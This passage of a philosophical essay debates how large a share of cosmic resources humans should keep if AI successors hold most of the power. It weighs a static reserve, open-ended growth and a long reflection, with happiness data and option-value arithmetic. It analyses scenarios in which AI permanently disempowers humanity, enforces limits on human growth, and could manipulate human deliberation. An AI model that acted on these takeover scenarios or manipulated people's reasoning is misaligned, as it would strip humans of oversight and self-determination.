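The last column should not be read as a forecast, because a country that already scores 7 out of 10 for life satisfaction cannot gain another 9.3 points. The pattern between countries must therefore end well before a thousandfold rise. The steeper slope between countries may also partly reflect other features of rich countries. When Fors Connolly and colleagues adjusted for how far people trust each other, the link with output weakened, and they do not claim that output causes the difference. The American slope could continue for much longer, but it is so shallow that a defender of the reserve could accept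 it and still argue that humans would lose little.

Few studies cover very rich people. BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) describes one that Killingsworth published independently. People worth millions or billions rated their satisfaction with life between 5.5 and 6 out of 7, compared with about 4.6 for people earning around $100,000 and just above 4 for people earning $15,000. Windfalls are better evidence of cause and effect, and the gains from them look smaller. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues describe a comparison of 137 lottery winners, who had won about $200,000 on average, with people who had won little or nothing. The winners were under more stress in the first year, and their well-being was slightly better after two years.

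This evidence does not settle what would happen if all of humanity became a thousand times richer. Today's billionaires may get some of their satisfaction from being richer than everyone around them, which general growth could not reproduce. On the other hand, they can buy only what already exists. They cannot yet buy a cure for ageing, for example, which a civilisation that grew for another thousand years might develop. The surveys also measure how good people's lives feel now, so they would miss any benefit that came as extra years of life.

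A static reserve would not make people feel poor if they compare themselves mainly with other people, however rich the successors became. But people who came to compare themselves with the successors would probably feel poor under any of the proposed settlements, including a fixed 1% of everything.

### Most people have little power already

People may also overestimate how much a loss of power would change their lives. Ordinary people today have almost no influence on prices, elections, scientific research or the algorithms that determine what appears on their phones. Booms and slumps arrive without warning, and nobody asks them whether they want a new technology. Even so, most of them are reasonably happy and find meaning in their families, friends, work and hobbies. If AI systems replaced the bankers, officials and engineers who now make the important decisions, daily life might go on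 much as before, or improve. Many descendants of European aristocrats have lost their families' political power but live longer and more comfortably than their ancestors.

This comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks that life without control over the future must be miserable. But people who are individually powerless can still act together. A single vote hardly ever decides an election, yet voters regularly remove governments, and strikers can stop a railway. Rulers have also needed their subjects as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, while AI successors that could fill these roles themselves would not need people. The comparison also leaves out the minority who take part in science or politics, and the many others who hope their children will.

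It also isn't an argument for a freeze, because the comfortable future it describes depends on new medicine, growing wealth and successors who share some of both. In its more ambitious form, humans receive perhaps a billionth of the reachable galaxies, or about 17. People can do without control and still have good reason to want rising living standards.

### A stationary state that people choose, and one that others impose

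Mill hoped that people would "be content to be stationary, long before necessity compels them to it." Daly wrote that stocks held at a chosen level need not be "frozen for all eternity", since a society might later decide to grow or shrink to a different one. The leisurely country in Rawls's example can start saving again. In all three cases, the people who live within the limit set it themselves and can change it. In a static reserve, the successors would enforce the limit, and humans could not lift it.

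Suppose people in two valleys live equally simple and pleasant lives. In one, the residents vote every ten years on whether to build a road over the pass. In the other, guards from outside stop anyone who tries to build one. A survey might find people equally satisfied in both, but only the first valley's residents could respond if a new disease arrived or the young people wanted something different. The contentment of the first valley's residents is also better evidence that the life suits them, because they have repeatedly had the chance to give it up.

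Defenders of the reserve can answer that nobody chooses the society they are born into, and that a majority which votes for a steady state imposes it on everyone who voted against. Daly's birth licences would indeed bind people who wanted larger families, but those people could campaign to change the law, whereas campaigning would have no effect for the inhabitants of a reserve. A founding vote to accept the reserve would help only partly, since later generations would have no say in it.

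Natural limits such as the speed of light do not wrong anyone. Rawls treats natural facts as neither just nor unjust, and applies those words only to how institutions deal with them. A ceiling on humanity's share that the successors enforce is an institution, so they would owe humans a justification for it.

Some limits are easier to justify than others. A country that may not annex its neighbour can still save, invent and trade, and few people would say its border forces it to be stationary. If the successors kept humans out of places where successors already lived, but let humans develop as they liked at home and buy or claim land elsewhere, humans would be in much the same position as the leisurely country. The static reserve goes further and closes off unclaimed resources too.

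Humans could also freely choose a stationary state and later find that they could not leave it. Mill noticed a version of this problem. Though generally indifferent to growth, he thought a country should not fall far behind its neighbours, because that would put its independence at risk. If the successors' resources grew a thousandfold while humans stood still, humans would need the successors' permission to start growing again. Humans would therefore have to secure the right to change their minds before they stopped growing.

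## The case for open-ended human development

Supporters of open-ended development want more than a right to resume growth later. They believe a permanent ceiling on human development would be one of the worst outcomes for humanity short of extinction, even if everyone under it lived comfortably. They argue that it would waste most of the good humanity could achieve and wrong the people it held back. AI successors might make up for the waste by achieving great things themselves, but that would not help the people they had held back.

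### Survival as an existential catastrophe

Philosophers use the term "existential catastrophe" for more than extinction. In 2013, Nick Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes into four classes: extinction, permanent stagnation, a badly flawed realisation of humanity's potential, and ruin after a good start. Humanity stagnates permanently if it survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* notes that Bostrom's list includes "plateauing", in which progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above the present level but far below maturity.

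The opening offer fits this description because it forbids people to live better even when they discover how. An offer that limited only territory might not fit, since people confined to the Earth could still learn everything about medicine, materials and minds, and so reach technological maturity on a small scale. They would fit better in Bostrom's class of flawed realisation, which includes civilisations that reach maturity and do little with it.

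Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines existential risks as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Ord thinks this potential is vast because the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and humanity could have trillions of years if it learned to live elsewhere. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, Ord says that if our potential greatly exceeds the current state of civilisation, anything that simply locks in that state is an existential catastrophe. Ord compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at first but may lose most of the life it could have had.

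A static reserve is a catastrophe by Ord's definition only if humanity's potential is much greater than what it has now and the reserve would preserve very little of that potential. Someone who agrees with Mill might think that a world of eight billion secure and cultivated people is already worth half as much as the best possible future. On that view, a reserve would preserve half of humanity's potential and so would not be a catastrophe.

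*Sequence summary*, an essay on the vocabulary of this debate, makes the related objection that the concept covers a civilisation that lives happily on Earth until the Sun dies but never spreads through the universe. The essay favours a population ethics that would recommend spreading, but considers the definition needlessly biased towards it. The criticism is fair, because calling the reserve a catastrophe assumes that growth is valuable and so cannot show that it is.

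Whether a small human share counts as an existential catastrophe may also matter less than it seems to. Bostrom once proposed that people trying to do the most good impartially should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many other ways of improving the future have a comparable expected value. If so, bargaining for a larger human share could be well worth it even if a small one is no catastrophe.

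### If the successors realise the potential instead

Suppose AI successors fill the galaxies with art, science and happy lives while humans stay in their reserve. Taken literally, Ord's and Bostrom's definitions might not count this as a catastrophe. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord as saying that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to. Bostrom uses the word for all intelligent life that originates on Earth, since there is no reason to think that the boundaries of our species match what we value. AI successors would meet Bostrom's condition, and they would meet Ord's if they could respond to moral reasons.

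The philosopher Hilary Greaves reaches a similar conclusion in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). She argues that, from an impartial point of view, even the replacement of humans by AI need not be a catastrophe, provided the AI is intelligent and sentient. Replacement by AI that felt nothing might not be a catastrophe either, if that AI went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. Ord's examples of catastrophe include a world in which we deliberately replace ourselves with machines that turn out to be incapable of feeling. The complaint about waste is therefore only as strong as the doubts about what the successors would be and do.

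The complaint that humans would be wronged does not depend on those doubts. The parents in Ord's example could not defend themselves by pointing out that the neighbours' daughter had become a surgeon, because their own child would still have lost an education.

Humanity, however, is not a single person who grows up. Each inhabitant of a reserve could live a full life by today's standards, so a defender of open-ended development has to say which people the ceiling would wrong. The clearest cases are people who want something it forbids, such as a patient whose disease researchers could have learned to cure, or friends who want to settle another planet. It is harder to say that the ceiling wrongs people who would never have wanted to go beyond it.

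### Why humans might survive in comfort with very little

Permanent disempowerment could be likely because it requires so little goodwill from AI successors. AI systems learn from vast amounts of human writing, and their developers try, with partial success, to give them humane values. The successors might therefore care about us roughly as much as we would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Few people would give the octopuses a large part of the world's wealth, but most would not let them die out if saving them was safe and took almost no resources.

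The successors would also have little reason to treat humans badly. Farmers keep chickens in cramped cages because it makes eggs cheaper, and conquerors mistreated their subjects to extract labour and taxes. Successors with mature technology would gain no such benefit from humans. But being useful has also sometimes protected people, so the lack of a motive for exploitation is reassuring only if the successors also have goodwill towards humans.

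Once the successors decided to keep humans, they could look after them extremely well. Good medicine, competent government and protection from accidents depend mainly on knowledge, which the successors would have in abundance. They could also leave people real challenges and decisions of their own. But knowledge would not give the successors unlimited matter and energy. A given quantity of matter supports only so much computation, and the expansion of the universe limits how much matter anyone can ever reach.

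Curing every disease in the human reserve would require almost no sacrifice from the AI successors, but letting its inhabitants grow into their equals would mean giving up a large part of what the successors want for themselves. A superintelligence wholly devoted to humans would make that sacrifice, while one that was only slightly benevolent would repair every other harm but not let humans become its equals.

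The premise about goodwill is easy to doubt, because humans have wiped out many species and destroyed whole societies that they could have spared with little sacrifice. But humans also spend a small part of their wealth on saving endangered animals and old buildings. If the successors spent a similar fraction of their wealth on humans, it would be more than enough.

Successors could give up a wide range of fractions of the reachable starlight and still leave humanity alive with only a tiny share. This answers another objection, that the outcome requires an unlikely balance because humans would die out if the successors cared slightly less and would get a real share of power if they cared slightly more. Present human energy use is about 5 × 10⁻³⁴ of the reachable starlight, and the Milky Way produces about a billionth of it. Successors willing to give up any fraction between those two would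 produce this outcome, and the larger fraction is about 2 × 10²⁴ times the smaller. Today's scale is at the bottom of this range, so the forecast is no special reason to expect a reserve of that size.

Humans could have a small territory without losing influence. *Sanctuary for Humans* proposes walling off the Earth or the Solar System for humans forever, so that people can decide what should become of the rest of the universe without fearing for their own survival. One reader replied that humanity could survive without controlling the future, and that an AI with only a little kindness would grant survival and nothing more. Humans would then keep their home but have no say over the rest of the universe.

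How bad disempowerment would be also depends on how many people would mind it. Some people may care a great deal about being able to match the most capable minds one day, while others may not care at all. If few people wanted to grow that far, the successors could keep that option open to all of them while giving up much less.

### What the three minimum levels would provide

Bostrom and Shulman very tentatively suggest three minimum levels. The lowest, a fantastically good life for everybody, includes open-ended development among its "posthuman" options. They do not say how much energy this level would take. If it took 100 times what people use now, the total would be 2 × 10¹⁵ watts, or about 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. It would take far more energy if the posthuman options included becoming as capable as the largest successors. A promise of options is therefore hard to evaluate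 until somebody specifies the resources that go with them.

Their next level gives each person at least a quadrillionth of everything within reach. For eight billion people that comes to:

8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻¹⁵ = 8 × 10⁻⁶, or 0.0008% of the total

Humanity would have about 160,000 of Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies, and each person would control as much starlight as 100,000 Suns produce. That share is still only about a twelfth of the 0.01% that humans would get under the 99.99% compromise. The highest level, 10% for humanity as a whole, is 12,500 times as large as the 160,000-galaxy share and would give each person a quarter of a galaxy.

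The table applies the same logarithmic model as before, in which every tenfold increase in resources does humans the same amount of good.

| Minimum level | Power | Fraction of reachable starlight | Part of the possible human gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very good life, at 100 times present energy use | 2 × 10¹⁵ W | 5 × 10⁻³² | 6% |
| A quadrillionth for each of eight billion people | 3 × 10⁴¹ W | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 85% |
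| 10% for humanity | 4 × 10⁴⁵ W | 0.1 | 97% |

On this model, the quadrillionth looks like an excellent compromise. It would give humans 85% of what they could gain and leave the successors with 99.9992% of everything. Raising the human share to 10% would add only 12 percentage points for humans, with a much greater loss to the successors. The figure for the very good life is low partly because the model assumes that nobody is ever close to having enough. If people's values were satiable, that level might already give them nearly everything they wanted.

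The quadrillionth also needs a rule about who counts as "everybody". If every new person received one, the universe would run out at 10¹⁵ people, 125,000 times the present number. A population that grew by 1% a year would reach that number in about 1,200 years. The 10% level avoids this problem because it sets humanity's total, though each person's share would shrink as the population grew. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that the dead might have a claim, perhaps to more than 1% of humanity's allocation, since people today could still carry out their wishes.

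Bostrom and Shulman raise a separate concern about the safety of standing still. A society with access to unclaimed resources in space could soon dwarf one without, leaving the smaller society powerless in a conflict. If humans start with 1% of all resources and the total grows a thousandfold, keeping a fixed fraction leaves them outmatched 99 to one, as before, but keeping a fixed amount leaves them outmatched 99,999 to one. The difference might not matter much in a war, since humans would probably lose even at 99 to one. Keeping a fixed fraction would stop their relative position from getting worse, but they would still need other protection, such as institutions that the successors could not easily overturn.

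### Resources as years of life

The logarithmic model would greatly understate the value of a larger share if length of life, unlike luxury, rises in proportion to resources.

In the epilogue of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario with the citizen's dividend, people can trade their claims on space for assets on Earth, so those who were rich before advanced AI end up with far more of the cosmos than others. The owner of a thousand galaxies would have about a thousand times as much usable energy as the owner of one, and could keep thinking and living about a thousand times as long. People in rich countries no longer die of famine, but some still die because they lack housing or cannot afford medicine. Similarly, the poor in a far richer world might die because they had run out of energy.

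The basic relation is simple. If a person has a store of energy E and uses power P, the store lasts for:

L = E / P

A static reserve fixes humanity's power use, P, at today's rate but leaves the total energy, E, unspecified. A star like the Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules over its ten-billion-year life. If people could store all of it without loss, it would supply humanity's present energy use for about 2 × 10²³ years, far longer than any star will shine. Any fixed stock would still run out eventually, so a promise to supply today's energy use forever would require unlimited fuel. The successors would have to specify whether they were offering a fixed stock or a permanent supply.

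Lifespan may grow more slowly than resources. People who lived for millions of years would probably want to remember more than a present-day brain can hold, so their minds would have to grow. If the power needed to run a mind were c times its age, the energy needed to reach age L would be c × L² / 2. A thousandfold increase in resources would then make a life only about 32 times as long. If old memories took little energy to store and people seldom consulted them, lifespan would grow more nearly in proportion to resources.

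People also may not want so much life. In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams discussed an opera heroine who, at 342, has lost all interest in living. Williams argued that a person with a constant character would eventually exhaust everything that made life worth continuing, while a person who changed enough to avoid this might become someone whose future the original person had no reason to care about. If Williams is right, people have a use for perhaps a few centuries of life, and a reserve that allowed medical progress could provide that much. But many people would like to find out for themselves, and they could stop if they grew tired of it.

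Much else that people value would take little computing power to provide in virtual form. A reader of *Sanctuary for Humans* pointed out that a simulated beach only has to look right to the people on it, so it should not take much more computing power than simulating the people themselves. But a convincing imitation of an answer is worthless to a mathematician who wants to know whether a conjecture is true. The desires for truth and for more time best support the view that human values are not satiable.

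### The argument from capabilities

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum would judge a settlement by what people are able to do and be, more than by what they own or how satisfied they feel. Sen points out that someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but could choose to eat. Similarly, a contented villager who could have become an astronomer has something that an equally contented villager who never had the chance lacks. People living in a reserve could therefore be worse off than people outside it even if a survey found both groups equally happy.

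Nussbaum's version sets a high minimum for everyone but does not necessarily require room for growth beyond it. She lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, imagination and thought, play, and control over one's political and material environment, and argues that societies should secure a threshold level of each for everybody. For the capability of life, the threshold is a life of normal length. A well-run reserve could meet most of these thresholds without growing. Political control would be the hardest to provide, because the inhabitants could vote on everything except the limit on the reserve's growth.

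Sen declines to fix a list of valuable freedoms and leaves people to work out through public debate which ones they have reason to value. This fits open-ended development better than a fixed list would, because people may come to value things that nobody has yet imagined. A permanent ceiling on humanity's share would settle part of that debate in advance.

### Does a capacity to benefit create a claim?

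All these arguments start from the fact that humans could benefit from having more, but that benefit does not always entitle them to it. A talented pianist is not entitled to her neighbour's piano just because she would enjoy it more, though a talented child does seem entitled to go to school. The neighbour already owns the piano, while a prosperous town can provide a school without taking anything its residents badly need. Nussbaum thinks human capacities can have a moral claim to be developed, but only if we judge them valuable, which rules out a capacity for cruelty.

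By these standards, humans have a good claim to some growth, since the first steps would use unowned resources and the successors would give up almost nothing. The claim weakens as the human share grows and the successors have to give up more.

The successors could make the same arguments for themselves. They too could live longer with more energy, and a 19-watt digital mind would get far more years out of the same energy than a human would. Bostrom and Shulman note that on some accounts of moral status a baby matters more because of what it can become, and that the potential to become a "supermind" could raise a being's status even further. They add that a boulder would not have this kind of potential just because the technology existed to turn it into a superintelligence. An AI system that needs only a modest increase in computing power to become one has more potential than a system that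 needs an enormous increase. Humans would need extensive rebuilding, so they might rank low on this kind of potential.

Equal shares are a possible solution, but their size depends heavily on who is included. If eight billion humans divided everything equally with eight trillion existing successors, humanity would get about 0.1%, which is ten times its share under the 99.99% compromise. If the division also included every 19-watt mind that the reachable starlight could support, each human would get 19 watts, less than 1% of what a person uses now. Supporters of open-ended development therefore need a reason to give priority to those who already exist.

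A more modest claim is that nobody should stop humans from growing without a good reason. The successors could claim the same freedom without contradiction. But they would be faster, so they would also have to agree to leave some resources alone until humans could use them.

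## The case for deciding later: option value and the long reflection

The fourth position is that humans and successors should leave the size of the human share open until they know more. Nobody knows whether the successors will be conscious, whether a thousandfold increase in resources would transform human lives or barely improve them, or whether people would still want to be alive after ten thousand years. Anyone who wants to fix the share now, at whatever size, has to guess.

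While the decision stays open, the resources that the successors hold back for humans do little good. Whether waiting is worth that loss depends on how likely people are to learn something that changes the decision.

### When waiting pays

Economists developed the basic model while studying what to do with wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, studied irreversible decisions whose consequences may become clearer with time. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that its owner can preserve or clear for farming. The owner knows the value of the crops but not of the forest, which might contain valuable genes.

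In the chapter's example, preserving the forest permanently yields 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it does not, while waiting one period and then clearing it yields 140. If the two cases are equally likely and clearing the forest immediately yields 200, an owner who had to make a final choice now would clear it, because preserving it yields only 190 on average. An owner who waits can keep the forest if it turns out to be valuable and clear it if it does not, which yields 230 on average, 30 more than clearing it immediately.

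For the human share, the irreversible act is to let the successors use up resources that humans might later have wanted. Let c be the cost of keeping those resources available, p the probability that reflection shows human development to be the better use of them, and g the amount that human development would then add. Compared with a static reserve, waiting yields on average:

p × g − c

Waiting is better than freezing humanity's share when p × g is greater than c, where p is the probability that humans should get more, g is the value gained by giving them more if they should, and c is the value lost by waiting. If p is 1%, g is 1,000 units and c is 2 units, waiting is 8 units better than freezing the share. If a mistaken grant wasted 50 units, giving humans the resources immediately would lose 39.5 units on average (0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 50 = −39.5). So in this example, even someone who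 is 99% sure that humans should get nothing more has a reason to wait.

The value of learning in this example is 10 units, while the net value of waiting is 8. If c were 12, waiting would lose 2 units, even though people would learn just as much. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) shows that economists have used the term "option value" for both the value of learning and the net value of waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, found that another economist had confused the value of learning, which is never negative, with the net benefit of preservation, which can be. Arrow and Fisher had themselves pointed out that an irreversible action can still be the right one.

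Waiting is also useful only if someone can resolve the uncertainty, as the OECD chapter notes. But some information comes only from acting. Fisher and Hanemann call this "dependent learning" and give the example of oil off the California coast, where companies drill exploratory wells to find out how much there is. How people would use much longer lives is partly a question of this kind. Humans could not answer it by debating inside a static reserve, so the waiting period would have to include some experiments with the disputed kinds of development.

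There is little evidence about how large option values are in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which the chance to learn mattered much less than the choice of how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. But in a survey about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa, respondents valued the chance to learn for another year at more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement, though only 158 people took part. The model alone cannot show that humans and successors should wait, because that depends on what they would lose by waiting.

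### From the long reflection to viatopia

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a "long reflection" before humanity commits civilisation to any one direction in space. In a 2018 interview quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), he imagined perhaps ten billion people spending 10,000 years working out what is ultimately valuable, once they had reduced the risk of extinction to almost nothing. In another interview that year, he suggested that the reflection might last a million years.

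The main reason for a long reflection is that we are likely to be wrong about some moral questions. Aristotle was brilliant and devoted to ethics, yet he defended slavery, and MacAskill thinks people today are probably making mistakes that their descendants will find just as appalling. Humanity may last for billions of years, so spending 10,000 years on reflection would be like a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career.

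MichaelA also quotes Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which suggests "centuries (or more)" for the long reflection, and longer for a decision about settling other galaxies. Ord compares the process to the Renaissance, when scholars and artists pursued projects across several centuries while ordinary life went on. People could act before they finished reflecting, as long as they were confident enough about the general direction before each irreversible step.

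In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill discusses a long reflection lasting many centuries and gives more weight to practical experiment. Different societies would try different ways of living, and fairly free migration would give some evidence of which ones people preferred. He would also stop any one culture from becoming powerful enough to conquer the rest.

Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) argues that humans need to correct deep flaws in themselves before they build very powerful technology. In a reply, Ord wrote that the long reflection should ideally last thousands of years and should come before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. If AI successors already hold most of the world's power, it is too late for that order, and humans could reflect only with the successors' permission.

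MacAskill's newer concept, viatopia, is better suited to that situation. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), which MacAskill wrote, defines it as a transitional society well placed to reach a future close to the best possible one, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. MacAskill thinks people can agree on what would put a society in a good position before they agree on where it should go, just as people lost in the wilderness know to climb to higher ground and look around even though they may not know where they should end up.

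The newsletter version of the essay, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, which MacAskill places at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A society with a 60% chance of that outcome and a 40% chance of a worthless one would qualify. If a secure Earth with no prospect of anything more were worth only 1% of the best outcome, it would fall below the threshold.

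Viatopia could be brief, because superintelligent thinking could complete the reflection quickly. The reflection could also take place across many communities instead of in a single worldwide debate. MacAskill mentions Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which communities pursue their own ideals and anyone may leave. He also counts material abundance and scientific knowledge among the goods a viatopia could provide, since both help a society whatever it aims for, so humans could grow richer while they decide.

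But the definition does not refer to humans in particular. If successors were on track to create a near-best future by themselves, their world could be a viatopia even if the human share were permanently fixed. MacAskill's provisional list of desirable conditions includes keeping a wide variety of futures possible, but we would still need an argument that these should include futures with a larger human share.

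### The price of delay

The classic argument about delay is in Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003), which estimates that every second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses about 10²⁹ potential human lives if people live as computer emulations, or 10¹⁴ if everyone stays biological. Bostrom nevertheless argued against haste. The loss is a tiny fraction of what remains, so a utilitarian should accept a delay of over ten million years to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point.

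Ord puts the yearly loss at about one part in five billion of what humanity could reach. The figure is easy to check. A signal sent today could eventually reach places that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away, and this distance shrinks by about one light year every year. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so the fraction of the volume lost each year is about three times the fraction of the radius lost:

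3 × 1 / (16.5 × 10⁹) = 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

The reachable volume shrinks by one part in 5.5 billion each year, close to Ord's rounded figure. With 17.5 billion galaxies within reach, about three become unreachable each year, which also matches Ord's estimate. At this rate, 1% of the volume would be out of reach after about 50 million years. Bostrom's figure of "over ten million years" for the same trade-off is more cautious but compatible with this estimate.

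The table applies Ord's rates to the lengths writers have proposed. Where a writer gave only a range, it uses a round number within that range.

| Length of reflection | Proposed by | Fraction of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 years | Ord (2020), "centuries (or more)" | 10⁻⁷ | 1,500 |
| 10,000 years | MacAskill (2018) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 30,000 |
| 50,000 years | Global Priorities Institute (2019), "perhaps tens of thousands of years" | 10⁻⁵ | 150,000 |
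| 1 million years | MacAskill (2018), second interview | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 million |

A reflection of 10,000 years would be worth the delay if it improved the expected value of the future by more than two parts in a million. Counting wasted starlight raises that threshold to about three parts in a million, because a star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years and a delay of 10,000 years would waste a millionth of its light. These figures assume that dark energy, which drives the acceleration of cosmic expansion, stays constant. If the acceleration stopped, the loss from delay could be much smaller, but under some other models civilisation would have much less time.

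The successors could set aside 0.01% of the reachable universe for humans and use the rest immediately. Delaying the use of only that part would lose about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ of everything. If humans turned out to do twice as much good with their part as the successors would, the gain, g, would be 10⁻⁴ of everything, so waiting would be worthwhile if the probability of this exceeded about three in a million. Reserving resources near the Sun would be a far greater loss to the successors during the early shortage, before they reached other stars.

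Delay looks different if we count only people alive today. Bostrom (2026) takes this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. On many of the paper's assumptions, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. The paper leaves out the impersonal aim of minimising existential risk, which might favour a different schedule.

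Humanity's share does not all have to be decided at the same time. A patient alive today could die waiting for a cure, but would lose very little if nobody decided for another thousand years who may settle a distant galaxy. The successors could share their medicine at once and divide the galaxies later.

### Would the wait do more harm than good?

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects that people constantly make irreversible changes without meaning to. Many small choices in the same direction can transform a society within decades, and reversing them would take enormous effort. Preventing such changes for centuries would require far more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war, and Hanson thinks it would amount to a world government. People might also grow used to a static world and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong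 consensus, a small group could make it last forever.

In the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord says the objection that a long reflection would ban all change is a straw man, because neither he nor MacAskill proposed that. They would postpone only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading humanity through the galaxy. This answers most of the complaint about intrusiveness, though it would still take a powerful authority to prevent anyone from leaving for other stars over a period of 10,000 years.

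In a world led by AI successors, that authority would already exist, so humans would not have to create it. But this makes Hanson's other worry more serious. If the successors held back human expansion until the reflection ended, and it never did, humans would in effect be living in a static reserve.

Another objection is that a society that stops growing may get worse at moral thinking. In trade and engineering, people who believe false things can see their firms fail or their bridges collapse. Without such tests, ideas could spread because they are appealing or because people are afraid to question them. And if total wealth never rose, one group could get richer only at another's expense, so people might use moral arguments mainly to win a bigger share. Mill expected the opposite, that people would improve morally once they were no longer absorbed in getting rich. No modern society has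 tried going without growth for long enough to show who is right.

A very long reflection that kept humans on Earth might end growth, though the long reflection does not require this. If human energy use grew by 2% a year, after about 460 years it would equal all the sunlight that reaches Earth. For most of a 10,000-year reflection, people would then have to improve their lives without using more energy. A reflection of a few centuries would largely avoid this problem, and so would one that let people use some resources elsewhere in the Solar System.

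### Would anyone act on the answer?

Lukas Gloor, who writes about reducing future suffering, argues in an article that MichaelA quotes that option value is worth little if the people who eventually decide are foolish or selfish. The worst futures are mainly ones in which careful and compassionate people have lost control, and an open option does no good there. Gloor still gives option value some weight because later generations will know more about the world.

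Generous successors could enlarge the human share later even if nobody had promised to reconsider it, and hostile ones could ignore any promise. An explicit option to reconsider would therefore matter most with successors who keep their agreements but volunteer nothing more. Such successors are quite plausible, since many people and companies behave this way.

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai argues that more time to think will not be enough, because people are bad at philosophy without realising it, care a great deal about status, and are easily misled by flattery or plausible arguments. Dai hopes that humanity has somehow made progress on these flaws over a very long period and might continue if nothing disrupts it. Ord largely agrees and sees correcting these flaws as part of the long reflection. Ord is more optimistic, though, because humanity has made great moral progress over the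 past three thousand years, even though often only a tiny number of people were free to think about such things.

The model can include these doubts. Let q be the probability that reflection finds the right answer if human development is valuable, and m the probability that those in charge then act on it. Waiting is worthwhile when p × q × m × g is greater than c. In the example where waiting gives up 2 units for a 1% chance of gaining 1,000, it is still slightly better than not waiting if q and m are both 50%, since the expected gain is 2.5 units. If both are 40%, the expected gain falls to 1.6 units and waiting is no longer worthwhile. Moderate pessimism can therefore defeat the case for waiting when waiting requires a large sacrifice. For the 0.01% share of the reachable universe, where the break-even probability was three in a million, setting q and m to 40% would raise it only to about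 19 in a million.

### Could the successors reflect on humanity's behalf?

A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether a safe and aligned superintelligence would be far better suited to these questions than humans. If so, humans would need no resources for reflection, because the superintelligence could do the thinking for them and tell them the result.

AI successors could hold the debate faster than humans. Ten billion digital minds running a thousand times faster than human brains would get through 10,000 years of debate in ten years. If each needed 19 watts at human speed, and power rose in proportion to speed, together they would use 1.9 × 10¹⁴ watts, about ten times what humanity uses now but less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. The successors might not even need to hold the debate. To protect human reflection from every harmful influence without blocking the useful ones,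 they would have to understand people extremely well, perhaps well enough to predict what people would conclude.

For some questions, it would not matter who found the answer. If humans want to know whether digital minds can suffer, a correct answer from the successors is as good as one from humans, if there is some way to check it. The same may be true of ethics if there are moral facts that any sufficiently good reasoner would discover.

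But humans would also be asking what they themselves would want after thinking carefully, and this question may have no single answer. One reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction* compared looking for one's true values to factoring an enormous number, because someone can use the best method they know and still miss a factor. Another replied that a number's factors don't depend on the method used to find them, whereas a person's values may simply be whatever a process they endorse leads to. A reader also pointed out that the order in which people learn things affects what they think of everything they learn later. Someone who starts with world history may reach different conclusions from someone who starts with Western philosophy.

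If several conclusions were equally faithful to what humans care about now, the successors could predict them all and still have to choose which to act on. They would also have a conflict of interest, since they would keep whatever humans did not claim. A court would be wary of letting even a wise and well-informed guardian decide how much money a child needs if the guardian inherits the rest.

Predicting a decision is also different from making it. If a pollster could forecast elections perfectly, most voters would still want to hold them, partly because a forecast doesn't commit anyone to anything. If the successors told someone that she would give up all her claims to space after a century of thought, she could reasonably reply that she had not given them up yet.

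In the 2018 interviews that MichaelA collected, MacAskill suggested that AI systems could supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while humans made the judgements. Humans might then hand over decisions gradually, possibly over a very long time. MacAskill was sympathetic to the idea that there are moral facts, but thought it would be reckless to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. The plan's weakness is that humans are susceptible to manipulation, as Dai describes. AI systems that supplied all the arguments might be able to lead people to almost any conclusion, and people would believe they had reached it themselves.

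Human judgement could still be useful as a check, even if it were worse than the successors'. Take a question with two possible answers that the successors get right 80% of the time and humans only 60%. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that they are right when they agree is:

(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 86%

When humans and the successors disagreed, the successors would be right 73% of the time, and both would know the question needed more work. Another copy of the same successor would add nothing, because it would make the same mistakes. Humans would also add nothing if they had learned everything they knew about the question from the successors.

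The successors' speed weakens the case for giving humans a large share to think with, but not the case for keeping resources available until the thinking is finished. If the successors could complete the reflection in ten years, waiting would lose two parts in a billion of the reachable galaxies instead of two parts in a million, so they would have even less reason to fix the human share before they knew the answer.

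### What humans would have to keep

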